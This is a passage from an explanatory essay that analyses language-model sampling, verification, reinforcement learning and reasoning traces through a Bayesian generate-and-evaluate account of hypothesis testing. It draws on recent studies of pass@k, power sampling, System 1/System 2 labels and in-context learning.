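This gives about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25, the result would be about 3,000. A score of 5 is almost eight times as probable from a wrong answer as from a right one, so an evaluator that used Bayes' rule would count it against the candidate, but a system that returns the highest-scoring candidate picks it.

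Changing only the selector can make a large difference. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) covers Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the 32 samples for a puzzle included both right and wrong answers, majority voting picked a wrong one 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a trained verifier.

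Iyengar also built a planner that uses a small set of problems with known answers to decide how to divide a fixed budget between models, samples and checks. On new problems it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. The planner comes close to putting resource-rational analysis into practice. Simon objected that an organism does not generally know the costs and benefits of further search, but his objection has less force when someone knows the price of each sample and can measure the results in advance.

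Sample-and-select fits the two-stage account best of the systems in the table. Unlike Ellis's model, it returns one answer, so it discards the probabilities that a re-weigher would use to judge a new case.

### Reinforcement learning as re-weighing

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer. Training on reward alone pushes a model towards producing only its highest-scoring outputs, so many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is then:

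new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The base model acts as the prior, and exp(reward ÷ β) acts as the likelihood. If the reward is the logarithm of a likelihood and β is 1, the formula is exactly Bayes' rule.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right 5% of the time. The best policy is then right 28% of the time with β = 0.5 and 89% of the time with β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the probability of a particular right answer that the base model gives one time in a million rises only to about one in 56,000. An answer with probability zero stays at zero however large the reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their proportions, so if the base model finds one proof four times as often as another, the trained model should too.

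Many recent training recipes drop the penalty, so the formula does not describe them. But the model still learns only from its own samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when none of the samples for a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, and argues that a curriculum can get past this limit.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k samples was right, a measure known as pass@k. Trained models did better with one sample, but on every benchmark the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters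 solved about 9% more problems within 128 samples than its trained version.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses were not the main reason for its success. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and was limited by it. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k.

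Their results also fit Korbak and colleagues' formula less well than expected. When they restored a small penalty, the model did about as well with one sample but much worse with 128. The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making each step more reliable can itself create an ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the problem 17% of the time. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps.

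A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By Yue and colleagues' measure, such a model already has the ability. Wang and colleagues count any success rate below about 2.3% as no ability. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how many attempts should count.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer another explanation for the fall in pass@k. Training usually draws about eight samples per problem. A problem with at least one success among the eight is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise coverage but can still narrow the range of solutions. Extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised the success rate with one sample from 37.3% to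 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight samples failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such training can only lower the probability of wrong answers, which leaves more for right answers whose probability was small but not zero. The result therefore agrees with the re-weighing account.

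Models can easily lose right answers that they rarely sample. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this loss to models committing to a wrong approach before a right one has appeared. If 1% of samples are right, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. The net gain from solving problems the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries, after subtracting the reverse cases, was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. In physics, 144 problems were solved only by the trained model, and 3.5% of these held up when Yang resampled the problems or read the solutions.

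The evidence so far suggests that this training mainly re-weighs hypotheses, though it also adds some new abilities at the edge of what the base model can do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. But the experiments compare open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the leading laboratories' models.

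### Sharpening without a reward

If training mostly sharpens what a model already does, sampling could do the same without any training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample whole answers in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power. On single attempts, they matched a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster method that literally proposes and re-weighs, building many candidates in parallel and giving each an importance weight.

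Here the evaluation uses the model's own probability. Sampling with a power of 2 deliberately repeats the double counting that raised "powers of two" from 54% to 71% in the Number Game. A power of 4, which Karan and Du used, would raise it to 88%. This helps when the model's most probable answer is right, but it adds no new evidence, so it can't help when that answer is wrong.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found this limit on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement, although it had added two to four percentage points on the easier MATH problems.

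Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the mixture kept some of the variety that training had removed.

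Reinforcement learning is more like amortised inference than like re-weighing hypotheses one problem at a time. Many rounds of checking shape the generator during training, and in later use it produces answers without those checks.

### Proposing and checking in one stream of text

A reasoning model writes out many steps of work before it answers. Within that text, a single network can propose an approach, test it, drop it and try another. On the AIME problems, the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' study used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. On one problem, the base model missed an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checked for it and got the right answer.

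Words like "Wait" are weak evidence of checking, though. Zhang and colleagues inserted such words by fixed rules and did not reproduce the benefit. In a small experiment by Yang, training halved the number of backtracking words per solution without changing accuracy on the problems the model finished both before and after training.

In a reasoning model, the text written so far influences both the next proposal and the next check. This is closer to Dasgupta and colleagues' Markov chain, where each step of the search starts from the current idea, than to Ellis's evaluator, which scores a finished list. Unlike either, a reasoning model has no fixed rule for accepting an idea, and the network that produced a mistake also has to detect it.

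Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave nine models tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. On HiToM, which uses stories about nested beliefs (such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks), OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at the highest. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 without reasoning and 0.481 with it, but 0.706 when the researchers cut its reasoning off at 1,500 tokens. On two simpler tests, reasoning effort made little difference.

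Reasoning models also did much better on HiToM when Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options. The researchers found that the models had been matching the story to the listed answers instead of deducing who believed what. In the two-stage account, the list had replaced the generator, and the evaluator was judging by rough fit. The models in this study are now several generations old.

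### Finding rules from examples

In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested language models on inferring rules from a few examples. The models were good at proposing rules but often misapplied them to new cases, even rules they had proposed themselves. They did much better when a computer program applied the rules. In Ellis's model, a language model likewise suggests concepts and Python code tests them.

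Applying rules is no longer such a clear weakness for models, although running code is still more reliable for exact rules, and current models routinely write and run their own. Yang found that even models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters got 85% to 91% of their finished solutions to MATH problems right. The same models got only 21% to 56% right on physics problems. Yang notes that a physics solver must first choose the governing principle and the relevant effects, and careful algebra can't repair a wrong choice. The difficulty is therefore in finding the right hypothesis, although physics problems don't require inferring a rule from examples. On a rule-learning task, GPT-5.2 managed with a single hypothesis at a time, which suggests that the strongest models now also propose better rules.

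### How much depends on the evaluator

AI has had some of its clearest successes on problems where checking is easy. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere for a map built from polynomials, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check it by computing the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

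Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. With a perfect checker, f is zero, and the chance of success equals the coverage. The only difficulty is then p, which is close to zero for blind search. The model contributed a generator good enough to make a search possible.

Most work has no such checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

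An evaluator that favours its own generator's output accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, so t ÷ f is close to 1 and more samples bring almost no gain. Meyer and Frederick found something similar in people, who were much more likely to get a subtraction wrong when they had produced the numbers themselves. The similarity does not show a common cause, but in both cases the practical remedy is to have someone or something other than the proposer do the checking.

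### Calling quick answers System 1 and long reasoning System 2

Many researchers now call a model's quick answers System 1 and its long reasoning System 2, but they disagree about which models fit each label. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time and can reason step by step. Roitman reserves System 1 for models that choose among options without writing anything. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, write that language models can be considered System 1 machines "by design" because they learn statistical associations.

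Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DualSpec*, apply the labels to single actions by an AI agent doing research on the web. They class writing a search query as System 2 and choosing which page to open as System 1. Their evidence is that leaving out the reasoning lowered one agent's success from 63% to 57% when it wrote queries, but not when it chose pages. This finding about where reasoning helps would be just as useful without the labels.

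Two studies from 2026 tested whether the dual-process labels predict behaviour. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents, run by six language models, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. In one condition, the shop preselected one product, a nudge that is supposed to work on automatic thinking. In another, a label showed that other shoppers favoured one product, a nudge that is supposed to work on reflective thinking.

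| Kind of agent | No nudge | Preselected product | Product with the social label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, reasoning off | About 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | About 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models that write no text | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

On average, reasoning made the agents less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the label, as Halimeh and colleagues had predicted from dual-process theory. The effects differed greatly between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 84% of preselected products without reasoning and 48% with it, but reasoning had a smaller effect on a smaller Gemini model. Halimeh and colleagues apply the analogy only to observable behaviour and do not claim that the agents have two systems.

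The last row comes from *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), which reports almost the same experiment on three fast models that their developers call System One. All three followed the preselected choice more than the label, which Kaltenpoth and colleagues read as a System 1 pattern. But the language models with reasoning switched off, which also stand for System 1, followed the label more. If both groups belong to System 1, then belonging to System 1 does not predict which nudge works better. The two studies used slightly different instructions and software, so their numbers are not strictly comparable.

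Following the label may also not be a mistake. In Kaltenpoth and colleagues' version, the label described the product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A Bayesian shopper who knew little else about two similar groceries would use this as evidence. Preselection carries much less information about a product, so resisting it is better evidence of deliberate evaluation than resisting the label.

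Abramski and colleagues studied how knowledge is organised rather than how quickly answers are produced. They built networks of words, using free associations to represent System 1 and dictionary definitions and categories to represent System 2, and measured how strongly each network linked words along gender stereotypes. In the networks built from human data, the System 2 networks were consistently less biased than the System 1 networks. The networks built from two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed no consistent pattern. Larger models may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that two kinds of processing in a model have the same strengths and weaknesses as in a person.

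Evans and Stanovich defined Type 2 processing by its need for working memory. The best argument for the analogy is that a reasoning model's written working serves as a store that the model can consult. But AI models are mostly labelled by how long they take to answer, and Evans and Stanovich warned against defining the types by speed.

### Whether language models sample and infer as Bayesians

The account assumes that a generator proposes hypotheses at random with certain probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but people seldom sample in proportion to these probabilities. For example, Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a common setting of temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

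A temperature of 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power 1 ÷ 0.6 and rescales the results. If one token has 95% and another 5%, the second falls to 0.7%. Top-p sampling then keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 95%, so it discards the second token. If the right hypothesis begins with that token, sampling will never produce it, and an evaluator cannot weigh it.

Sharpening each token is also different from sharpening whole answers, which is what Karan and Du do. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with A and are split equally among ten endings, while the other 40% begin with B and all have the same ending. Raising token probabilities to the fourth power makes 84% of the answers begin with A. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power makes 99.5% of them begin with B, because the B answer has a probability of 40% and each A answer has only 6%.

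Reinforcement learning distorts the frequencies further. Among 16 responses from each model, Zhang and colleagues counted 15.6 different openings for the base model and 3.2 for the trained one. How often such a model gives an answer is a poor guide to how strongly the evidence supports it.

A model might still infer like a Bayesian from examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) showed how this could arise. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and examples in a prompt give the same sort of clue. Their proof assumes a simplified kind of training text.

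Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. The learner's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the probability it gives each observation. For example, a learner that starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally probable and then sees one head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. A second head would raise that forecast to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, these average 2/3. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should.

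Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Models began with poor priors about coins, but given enough tosses they updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from the priors. This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' findings, because broadly correct updating can still fail an exact test like theirs. Both studies predate current models, and coin tosses are far simpler than open-ended rules. In the Number Game, which gives at most four examples, a learner that updated correctly from the wrong prior would still answer differently from people, as GPT-4 did when Ellis tested it on its own.
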